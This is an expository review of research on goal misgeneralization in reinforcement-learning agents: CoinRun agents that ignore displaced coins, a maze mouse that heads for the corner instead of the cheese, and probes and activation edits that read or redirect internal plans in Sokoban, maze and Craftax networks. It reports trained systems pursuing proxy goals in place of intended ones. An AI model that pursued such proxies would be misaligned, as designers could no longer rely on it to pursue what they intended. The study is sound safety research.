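Most of the agents that failed in altered versions of Breakout, Pong and Amidar stopped playing competently. In altered levels of CoinRun, agents still jump over obstacles, avoid enemies and reach the far end, but they often run past the coin, which was the only thing that earned reward in training. One could conclude from their surviving skills that they have a goal, but the wrong one. A sceptic could reply that they only have a habit of running to the right.

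### A coin in the wrong place

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so memorising a sequence of jumps does not help. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In these levels, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. When the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place in new levels, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

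Langosco and colleagues counted it as a capability failure if an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. They then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. When only 2 per cent of levels did, agents missed the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the misses further. Deaths and stuck agents seem to have become more common as the share rose, so the remedy may have slightly reduced capability.

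Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the test in their 2023 paper *CoinRun*. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. In the rest it died, got stuck or ran past. A program that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down did almost as well, collecting the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, because a randomly placed coin often lies in the path of anything heading right. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in plain view behind the agent.

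Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the result with a different learning algorithm and added a control with an invisible coin. Over 1,000 games, an agent trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same average reward whether or not it could see the coin. Seeing the coin therefore had little or no effect on where the agent went. Langosco and colleagues' results leave slightly more room for an effect, because their agents missed the coin less often than they estimated a policy that ignored it would.

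Shah and colleagues also trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level. In testing, it collected coins anywhere in the level. It had never met a coin in the left four fifths, so its success there supports attributing a goal to it in the behavioural sense, though a reflex of steering towards small yellow discs would also explain it. Either way, the result shows that this way of training can produce an agent that fetches a displaced coin.

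### Corners, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. In one, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position a little in training helped less than varying the coin's position had in CoinRun. The agent relied on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. But *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that one of the group's maze networks sometimes goes to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

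In a second maze game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was not obviously a mistake, because training had not settled whether the target was a line or a yellow object. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which follows up this experiment, calls the outcome goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek a line. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) further examines preferences among unfamiliar objects.

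In the third game, opening a chest earned reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent could do well by concentrating on keys, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced the value of its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the corner of the screen. The agent seems to have combined a proxy goal, collecting keys, with a perceptual failure, mistaking a picture of keys it already had for more keys.

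### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent that falls into lava straight away and an agent that jumps over the coin and runs skilfully to the end both score zero. A more competent agent can even score lower than a less competent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow a partner who knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed it through an obstacle course, collecting penalties all the way, and scored far below random play. When they instead turned the agent's picture upside down, it got stuck. Doing nothing in this game usually earns about zero, so the agent scored lower when it could still find its way around.

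To separate the cases, one has to look at what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of an agent's movements. On one, the agent is pursuing some reward function R. On the other, it is a "device", which carries out a fixed policy d without aiming at anything. Each explanation gives the trajectory a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

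where η(R) and η(d) are the weights given to each possible goal and each possible device before seeing any behaviour. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in testing is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories.

Since devices include every possible policy, every behaviour has a device that fits it perfectly. But there are so many devices that each starts with very little weight. A goal does better if it starts with more weight and predicts the agent's route from many different places. The formula therefore favours a short assumption that predicts a lot of behaviour, as the behavioural sense of a goal does.

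Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a probability of more than 0.999 that a trajectory taking the shortest path to the goal's former location came from an agent with a goal. For a trajectory that wandered at random until it happened on a memorised path, the probability was 0.07. The definition sorted these examples correctly, but the researchers had constructed them to be clear cases. The devices were also very simple, responding only to the type of square directly in front of them. A richer set of devices might change the result, especially for a behaviour as simple as running to the right.

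Nobody has done this calculation for CoinRun, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they also don't specify what counts as low reward, though they define goal-directedness formally. In practice, the diagnosis in CoinRun depends on people watching the agent and judging that it plays well.

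Shah and colleagues use a looser definition but also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they take to mean that a little further training would make it perform well. This rules out an agent that runs to the end only because it could never reach a displaced coin. Armstrong and colleagues' work suggests that CoinRun agents meet the condition at least partly. An agent that had learned ordinary CoinRun needed only 100,000 more time steps, with a reward for coins, to collect noticeably more of them. Shah and colleagues add that their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal, so even in a clear case of goal misgeneralization, a sceptic can still say that the agent has no represented goal.

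### What the network registers

Another possibility is that the agent would go for the coin if it recognised it. CoinRun agents do have perceptual failures. In 2020, researchers examined an agent that had trained on ordinary CoinRun for about two billion time steps. It saw one small image at a time and had no memory. It failed in about 1 level in 200, and when the researchers went through some of the failures frame by frame, they could usually see why. In one case, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. By the time the saw reappeared, the agent could no longer avoid it, so its death is not evidence that it was indifferent to saws.

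The network also detected objects that were not there. Its estimate of the chance of finishing a level once rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin. Another time, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent when the network misidentified the agent's crouching figure as a saw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect play.

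The researchers then impaired the network's perception by editing its weights to weaken its response to saws, and tested it on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while failures from other causes hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised failures caused by those enemies from 0.16 to 4.69 per cent. The first edit only partly blinded the network to saws, since invisible saws stopped the unedited network in 32.20 per cent of levels. The experiment was a repair test in reverse. The researchers knew they had damaged the agent's perception, so the resulting failures gave them no reason to revise their view of what it was pursuing.

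The same network also ran past displaced coins when other researchers tested it. In ordinary levels, seeing a coin had raised its estimate of success, but coins in unusual places generally did not. It may have learned to recognise a coin beside a wall rather than coins in general. But the displaced coins appeared in a slightly different version of the game from the one it had trained on, which may explain part of the change.

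Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found stronger evidence that the agent hardly registers the coin. They let a CoinRun agent ask an expert agent to choose its next action when it was uncertain. The agent seldom asked when it came to a misplaced coin, and asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. The researchers then trained a separate network to decide when the agent should ask. When this network was given the raw picture, it asked 11.4 per cent of the time with the coin on the screen and never without it. When it was given only the agent's internal representation of the picture, it asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin on the screen and 13.4 per cent without it, and seemed to base its decisions on ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent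 the coin at all.

If they are right, the failure is partly perceptual, but it differs from the Breakout failures. The Breakout agent had learned to use the ball's position, so restoring the familiar picture was enough. The CoinRun agent never needed to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, so it had little reason to learn how. Showing it the coin more clearly would probably not help unless a later part of the network used that information. In the four-link scheme, perception and the goal were separate parts that could fail independently. But when a network learns both from the same reward, it may fail to develop a perceptual ability because it lacks the goal.

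### Only a habit of moving right?

The evidence so far indicates that the coin does not guide the agent. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the end of the level does, using the two outputs that PPO trains. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates future reward. The critic's estimates guide the actor's learning but are not used to choose actions after training.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from various stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. If the actor had been aiming for what the critic valued, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, even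 though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall, and they call the actor's objective a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

People who watched the agent run past the coin said that it wanted to reach the end of the level, but it then ran past the end as well. This is the most useful CoinRun result for the sceptic. "Move right" could simply describe a habit, since an agent can keep moving right forever without achieving anything.

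One reservation about the permeable wall is that an agent aiming for it could lose its target by passing through. A network without memory responds only to the current picture, and from the far side the wall may not look like anything the network has learned to approach. This would not explain why the agent went through in the first place, but an agent that had only met solid walls might well press against a permeable one and fall through.

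The evidence rules out the simplest habits, such as a fixed sequence of button presses, which would fail in levels with new layouts. CoinRun networks trained on 100,000 levels finish about 99 per cent of new ones, while those trained on only 100 levels finish between 61 and 65 per cent, so skill in new layouts depends on varied layouts in training. But varying the layout does not separate the coin from the end of the level, which is why Langosco and colleagues' agents could be so skilful and still miss the coin.

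The evidence doesn't rule out more flexible reflexes, such as pressing right by default, jumping when there is an obstacle ahead and holding back when an enemy is close. An agent with these reflexes would dodge hazards in new levels, ignore coins, run through permeable walls and jump endlessly against solid ones. An agent that represented the goal of being as far right as possible, and chose its moves to reach it, would do the same. Both explanations fit everything that Langosco, Shah and Armstrong's groups report about the standard agent, but the reflex explanation assumes less.

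To separate the two hypotheses, experimenters would need a level in which moving right is a bad way of getting to the right. The agent could start on a platform with a barrier at its right-hand edge, so that it has to go left, drop down and pass underneath. The whole detour would have to fit on one screen, because the agent cannot remember what it saw earlier. Experimenters would also need to check that the agent can move left when it has another reason to, such as escaping an enemy. If the agent took the detour without practice, it would be hard to explain its behaviour as a habit of moving right. If it kept jumping at the barrier, that would fit the reflex hypothesis, but the agent might also have the goal and be unable to work out the route. Reversing the controls, so that the right button moves the agent left, would be much less informative, because a network with fixed weights and no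 memory cannot discover the change, whatever its goal.

The maze agent, a mouse, is harder to explain as having only a habit of moving in certain directions. The mazes that Langosco and colleagues used have only one route between any two squares, and the route to the upper right corner often starts by leading away from it. A mouse that only pressed up and right would get stuck in a dead end. This one reaches the corner from new starting points in new mazes, so assuming that it is heading for the corner predicts moves that a tendency to go up and right would not. It could still be a reflex policy if nothing in its network represents the corner, and researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

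### Flies, black dots and coins

Each test of the CoinRun agent changed the description of its goal, from reaching the coin to reaching the end of the level, and then to moving right. One might doubt that further tests would ever identify the agent's true goal. Fodor's frog raises the same doubt more generally. Natural selection acts on what the frog catches, so it cannot favour aiming at flies over aiming at the black dots that usually are flies. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the frog's target could equally well be "a fly or a black dot". Fodor thought the problem serious enough to count against the theory of natural selection.

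Training in CoinRun has the same limitation. As long as the coin is at the end of the level, an agent that pursues coins and an agent that pursues the end earn the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is best for the second goal is very bad for the first. If a training method guarantees only that the agent is capable and does well on the first goal in training, it may produce an agent that pursues the second. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often.

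Tests after training can distinguish between goals that training could not. Moving the coin, for example, can distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. But no finite series of tests could exclude every alternative. A frog that snaps at specks might be aiming at dots, at small moving things or at anything that casts a certain shadow on its retina.

Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer that there need not be a precise fact about what the goal is. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, they argue that Fodor was wrong to assume that the frog has an inner goal with an exact content. If it doesn't, evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations those systems are likely to meet, rather than pick out the one correct goal from an infinite list.

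Nobody needs to decide whether the CoinRun agent aims to be far to the right or far from where it started if both goals would make it act the same way in any level that anyone is going to build. Human goals are often imprecise in this way too. Someone who wants a sandwich may not have settled whether a wrap would do, and it would be odd to conclude that this person doesn't want anything. So the lack of an exact answer to what the agent is pursuing doesn't show that it is pursuing nothing.

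The answer does not remove coarser differences, such as the one between an agent that turns back for a coin and an agent that jumps at the wall with the coin behind it. Anyone can set up a situation that shows this difference. Belrose and Pope add that a well-behaved system is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice", but this depends on knowing which situations will arise. The CoinRun agent behaved well in every situation its designers gave it until they moved the coin.

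On the other hand, Langosco and colleagues' result with 2 per cent of coins displaced supports Belrose and Pope's general outlook. Countless strange goals would fit a training set in which 98 per cent of coins lie at the end and the rest are scattered, yet the agents learned something close to fetching the coin. Agents are evidently more likely to learn some of the goals that fit their training data than others.

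### Making agents pursue the coin

Scattering a few coins during training works if the designer has thought of it and the reward is available in the altered levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried a method that uses no reward from those levels. Their algorithm, ACE, which is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, compares what it learned in training with images from 50 altered levels and generates different rewards that would fit the training data. It produced one reward for getting to the right and one for getting the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further practice on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. A version that used the average of the two rewards, with no human choice, reached 65.42 per cent. In the level where the standard agent had jumped against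 the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

Trinh and colleagues' agents also did better when they could ask for help. But asking at random moments worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its next action, and about as well as the best method that used no knowledge of the test levels. An agent that does not register the coin would have trouble noticing that the coin is in the wrong place.

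*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains mathematically why displacing the coin in a few training levels may or may not be enough to make an agent pursue the coin. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, and scale the reward so that an agent earns between 0 and 1 in each level. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it stops at one whose average reward is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, that policy may be the one that pursues the proxy.

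Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best possible result in a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward and π′ ranges over all policies. A second process, the adversary, looks for levels in which the agent's regret is high, and the agent practises on those. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, levels with the cheese elsewhere produce high regret, and the agent gets more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best by this standard is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of levels from the same game.

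They tested the idea in three small grid games modelled on Langosco and colleagues' mazes and chests. With ordinary random training, agents pursued the proxy until levels where the proxy and the intended goal diverged made up about 10 per cent of training in two games and about 1 per cent in the third, so the 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. Choosing levels by regret usually worked with smaller shares. The strongest version, which was given the best possible score in each level, worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to 1 level in 100,000. A version that estimated the best score did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, where high scores were hard to reach by chance and the adversary received misleading estimates of which levels had high regret.

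Choosing levels by regret does not help if no training level separates the goals and the adversary cannot create one. In one set of experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the adversary make edits that could move the cheese away from its usual place. This could prevent the failure even though every level in the original training set had the cheese in its usual place.

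## Maze, Craftax and Sokoban agents examined from the inside

The mouse that goes to the upper right corner instead of the cheese behaves as if it were heading somewhere, but it has a represented goal only if some state inside its network stands for the target and steers the mouse there. Researchers have looked for such states in several game-playing networks and got quite different results.

### One score per object

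Behaviour alone can at least suggest what to look for inside an agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross or a black ring, in a small maze. Twelve agents each learned to fetch one object, and another 96 learned to fetch one object and then trained again with a second. None of the 108 had ever faced two objects at once. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and counted how often it reached each one first. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape new to every agent, and ran 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs.

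To summarise an agent's choices, they gave each object a score s by the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. The scores predict choices by the rule

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Only the difference between two scores matters, so the odds for some pairs determine the odds for others. If an agent picks A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1, it must pick A over C with odds of 6 to 1. No set of scores could describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the data and predicted which object the agents would reach more often in the remaining pairs. They were right 89.73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

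So the agents' choices were consistent with one another, although training had never required them to choose between objects. But a very simple reflex would also pass this test. A network could give 2 points for a cross and 1 for anything red, then head for whichever part of the picture has more points. Its choices would be consistent because they all come from one scale. The scores also need not exist anywhere in the network, just as a chess player's Elo rating does not exist in the player's brain.

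Agents trained on one object and then another still favoured the first object's features when choosing, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to favour it more strongly and learned less about the second object's new features.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' weights, and training raises those weights until the value reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, that level is 1 and the agent learns every feature equally fast. Training on red crosses gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on red rings, red already contributes 0.5, so red and ring each rise by only 0.25, leaving red at 0.75, cross at 0.5 and ring at 0.25. The agent would then choose a blue cross over a blue ring, although its latest training rewarded only rings. A tester who knew only about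 that training might mistake this choice for a failure to pursue anything.

The full model allows the agent to learn some features faster than others and training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one object, and it predicted the choices of agents trained on two objects better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well. They used one type of network and trained each agent only once, so some details may be specific to their set-up.

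### Reading a network and changing it

While a network processes a picture, each of its units produces a number called an activation. To find out what information the activations carry, researchers often train a probe, a simple formula that predicts some fact from them, such as the position of an object. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not be using it. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes this point in a review of earlier work. A network receives the whole picture, and much of it may pass through several layers without affecting the choice of action. The probe might also be deducing the fact itself, so researchers compare it with a second probe that gets only the network's raw input.

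Showing that an internal state controls an agent's actions requires changing that state and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected. A large enough change will disrupt almost any network, so a different action is not sufficient evidence. The edit should change only the intended information and produce the expected behaviour more reliably than a random edit of the same size. Information that can be decoded from a network may not control its actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers could decode a map of the surroundings from a language model, but replacing activations in a single layer to change the represented position of the agent or its goal never changed the predicted action in 456 runs.

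### Channels that follow the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues examined one of fifteen mouse networks that Langosco's group had trained. During training, the cheese was always inside a square block at the corner of the maze, which ranged from the corner square alone for the first network to 15 by 15 squares for the last. The two networks with the smallest blocks did not go after cheese outside the corner region. Mini and colleagues chose the network with a 5-by-5 block, which had needed to find the cheese within the block but had never been trained with cheese elsewhere.

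They tested this network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside the block and the route to the cheese split from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. The researchers could predict whether it would with 82.4 per cent accuracy, using three distances in the maze. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the routes split, which improved the prediction even when they already knew how many steps the walk would take. An agent that planned its route would have little reason to use the straight-line distance, because there are walls in the way, so the mouse seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

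About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. They ran the network on one maze while replacing these 11 channels with their values from another maze. The most likely move where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

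A second comparison gave weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed the probabilities of the mouse's actions by 1.26 per cent when the other maze had its cheese in a random place, and by 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. Replacing 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed the probabilities by 0.5 to 0.6 per cent. The original 11 channels carry the position of the cheese to later parts of the network, but they also seem to carry a good deal of other information.

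The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set a single value in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. For a square t steps from the start, they calculated

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t),

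where p₁ is the probability that the mouse takes the correct first step on the shortest path, p₂ the probability that it takes the correct second step, and so on. P is therefore an average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These figures are probabilities per step, not the share of attempts in which the mouse reached its target. At 0.647 per step, it would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about once in 80 attempts, although it might still arrive after some wandering. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of registering cheese that the researchers did not find.

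Mini and colleagues could reliably redirect the mouse to targets in the upper right of the maze, but much less reliably elsewhere. Their success declined with the target's distance from the path between the mouse's starting point, at the lower left, and the upper right corner. It looks as though the edit adds a pull towards the chosen square and leaves the old pull towards the corner in place.

The researchers also tried to isolate what draws the mouse to the corner. They ran the network on a maze and on a copy with a path to a higher point in the corner, and recorded the difference in activations. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so. They also recorded the difference between a maze with cheese and the same maze without cheese. Subtracting that difference made the mouse much less likely to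 go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, so neither difference could be used to adjust the mouse's behavior in both directions.

The clearest target signal in this network is therefore for the cheese, which the mouse sometimes ignores, and the evidence that the network represents the corner is much weaker. The mouse's failure also differs from that of CoinRun agents, whose networks may barely represent the coin. When Mini and colleagues copied in channel values from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the network had a signal for cheese at that location, but the signal did not control the mouse's choice, and the mouse ignored the location much as it often ignores real cheese there.

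### No goal to swap in Craftax

Craftax is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns reward for completing increasingly difficult tasks. *Searching for Goals* describes an attempt to find and change the goals of a network with about 5 million weights, trained on the game for a billion steps. The researchers thought an agent with so many tasks might have a general ability to pursue whichever goal was current, and that they might be able to give it a different goal.

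The researchers first trained probes to read the agent's possible goals from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the game's description of the scene, since a player's surroundings and possessions usually make the next sensible task obvious. The researchers concluded that the agent does not appear to represent goals explicitly. The probe results are weak evidence for this, because even a probe reading a real goal signal could hardly do better than one given only the scene. It is better evidence that when the researchers used what the probes had learned to edit the activations, the agent did not take up other goals. The agent might still store a goal in a form that such simple probes cannot read.

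The researchers had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and discouraged large changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy.

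If the agent had the kind of goal slot that Belrose and Pope reject, we might expect to find a single place where "cows" could replace "coal". The researchers instead found separate sets of weights tied to particular goals. They think each transplant strengthened reflexes the agent already had, which they call goal-conditioned reflexes and could partly retarget. They found no sign of long-range reasoning that they could aim at a new target. Even this description may credit the original agent with too much, because the additional training could have created a tendency to hunt cows. In that case, a successful transplant would be weak evidence of what the agent was pursuing before.

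This result supports the sceptic, since it suggests that an agent can learn to play a large and varied game without any general mechanism for pursuing goals.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. Because the player cannot pull a box, one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Several groups have studied a type of network called a DRC, which plays the game well. It keeps a set of activations for each square of the board from one move to the next, and runs through its three layers three times before each move. It was trained model-free, meaning that nobody gave it a search procedure like minimax or rules for predicting the effects of its moves.

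Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether one of these networks had nevertheless learned to plan. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

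Bush and colleagues then watched the routes form, growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network replaced it with a longer one, and sometimes it switched a box to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later actions better. The researchers also give examples of the network planning successfully in unfamiliar levels, with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared during play. The sceptic's first premise was that an agent with a goal finds another route when circumstances change. This network seems to do that, though the researchers did not count how often.

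To test control, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations g at particular squares by adding the probe's own weights w for a direction:

g′ = g + w.

They also added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. When they edited the final layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size worked in 27.8 per cent of attempts for walking and 4.1 per cent for pushing a box.

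These were simple levels that the researchers had designed for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult standard levels and a more precise edit. They say that a network causally represents a plan if a simple formula m can read its future actions from its current activations,

a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k),

and can still do so after someone has changed the activations. Here z_t stands for the activations now, s_k for a later state of the game and a_k for the action the agent takes in that state. They trained several probes and measured both how well each one predicted and how often editing with it changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

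| What the probe reads | Prediction (F1) | Control, average | Control, best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the next push from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

F1 measures accuracy on a scale up to 100, penalising both missed cases and false alarms. The best case counts an edit as successful if any of the possible alternatives worked. The probe for the next box predicted it fairly well, but edits using that probe had almost no effect on what the agent did. The next target is close to what people would ordinarily call the agent's current goal, and edits using its probe had the least effect of all.

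When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. By Nagel's standard this is persistence, since the agent corrected for a disturbance to its own plan. So an edit can fail to have a lasting effect because the agent is good at pursuing its goal.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain why some of the probes had so little control. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory and found 59 that carry the planned routes. The earlier probes had combined these with other channels that were only correlated with them. Editing the relevant channels directly raised best-case control over the agent's movements from 20.7 to 53.2 per cent, and over the boxes from 82.5 to 86.3 per cent. When the researchers wiped what the 59 channels had stored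 from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, while wiping the same number of route channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

They could also trace the procedure in the weights. Some weights start short pieces of route beside boxes and targets. Others extend each piece one square at a time, with a bias toward going straight. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it so another can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

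### Sokoban failures that look aimless

DRC agents sometimes walk in a circle before touching any box, which lowers their reward and looks pointless. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently been circling to give itself time to plan. On some hard levels it instead acts too soon, pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early and spoiling the rest of the level, and waiting for six steps prevents this too.

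The network also fails on large boards. It had trained on 10-by-10 levels, and the part that chooses moves worked only at that size, so the researchers replaced that part with a simpler one. They then tested the network on zig-zag levels, which are long but otherwise easy. It solved levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones, however much computation time they gave it.

In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues repaired this failure. They multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.2, and the same network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. With a factor of 1.4 it solved a 40-by-40 level. They did not change the weights that start routes at the boxes and targets, so the network had originally failed because it lacked the ability to sustain a long enough route.

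This repair is more informative than restoring a familiar picture, which would also help an agent that relied on a lookup table. Strengthening part of a route-building procedure can only help an agent that has one, and no table of 10-by-10 positions contains the solution to a 40-by-40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. In 2024 they thought, with low confidence, that it did not search in the strict sense of comparing several plans by their predicted value, because they could find no representation of a plan's value. They now think that the strength of a route's activations plays a similar role. But those activations do not reflect the penalty of 0.1 for each step. The network tends to choose the shorter of two routes only because the shorter route's two ends meet sooner, and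 the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. Whether this counts as optimising depends partly on the definition. The network does build routes to targets and revise them, which is considerably more than the readable Pong agents do with their rules about paddle heights.

### Seeing the cheese and going for it

A sceptic can accept that channel 55 steers the mouse and still deny that it represents a goal. The edit may work by making the network detect cheese where there is none. Similarly, editing a moth's visual signals so that it sees a lamp in a different place could steer the moth without changing its tendency to fly towards lamps.

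A change in the moves of Shah's minimax player doesn't always mean its goal has changed. If someone alters its record of the board, it plays differently because it is pursuing the same win condition from false information. Its goal changes only when someone alters the win condition, and it then reads the board correctly but plays for a different result.

The maze results fit the perceptual explanation well. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese signal usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A signal recorded in one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese there was within about two squares of the same position. We would expect this limit if the signal recorded where the cheese was, because a setting that made the mouse seek cheese in general should work wherever the cheese was.

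One possible reply is that such a simple network may not separate representing where the cheese is from having the goal of reaching it. If registering cheese at some place has no effect except to draw the mouse there, the same state does both, and there may be no further goal to find. The mouse also does more than the moth, because mazes force detours, and a mouse that reaches the edited location must be combining the signal with information about the walls. I think this rules out the simplest reflex, in which the mouse just moves towards whatever it detects, but not a more complicated one that also responds to walls.

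The routes in the Sokoban network are harder to dismiss as perception, since they represent moves the agent has not made yet. But they are a plan rather than a goal. When Bush and colleagues edited the plan, the agent took a different route and still put the boxes on the targets. Every training level required that same outcome, so the network did not need a state that could be set to a different one. The preference for targets seems to lie in the fixed weights that start routes there. Changing those weights so that routes start at another kind of square could test this. If the network then delivered boxes to the new squares, and still found its way around obstacles, there would be a good case that the altered weights represent its goal.

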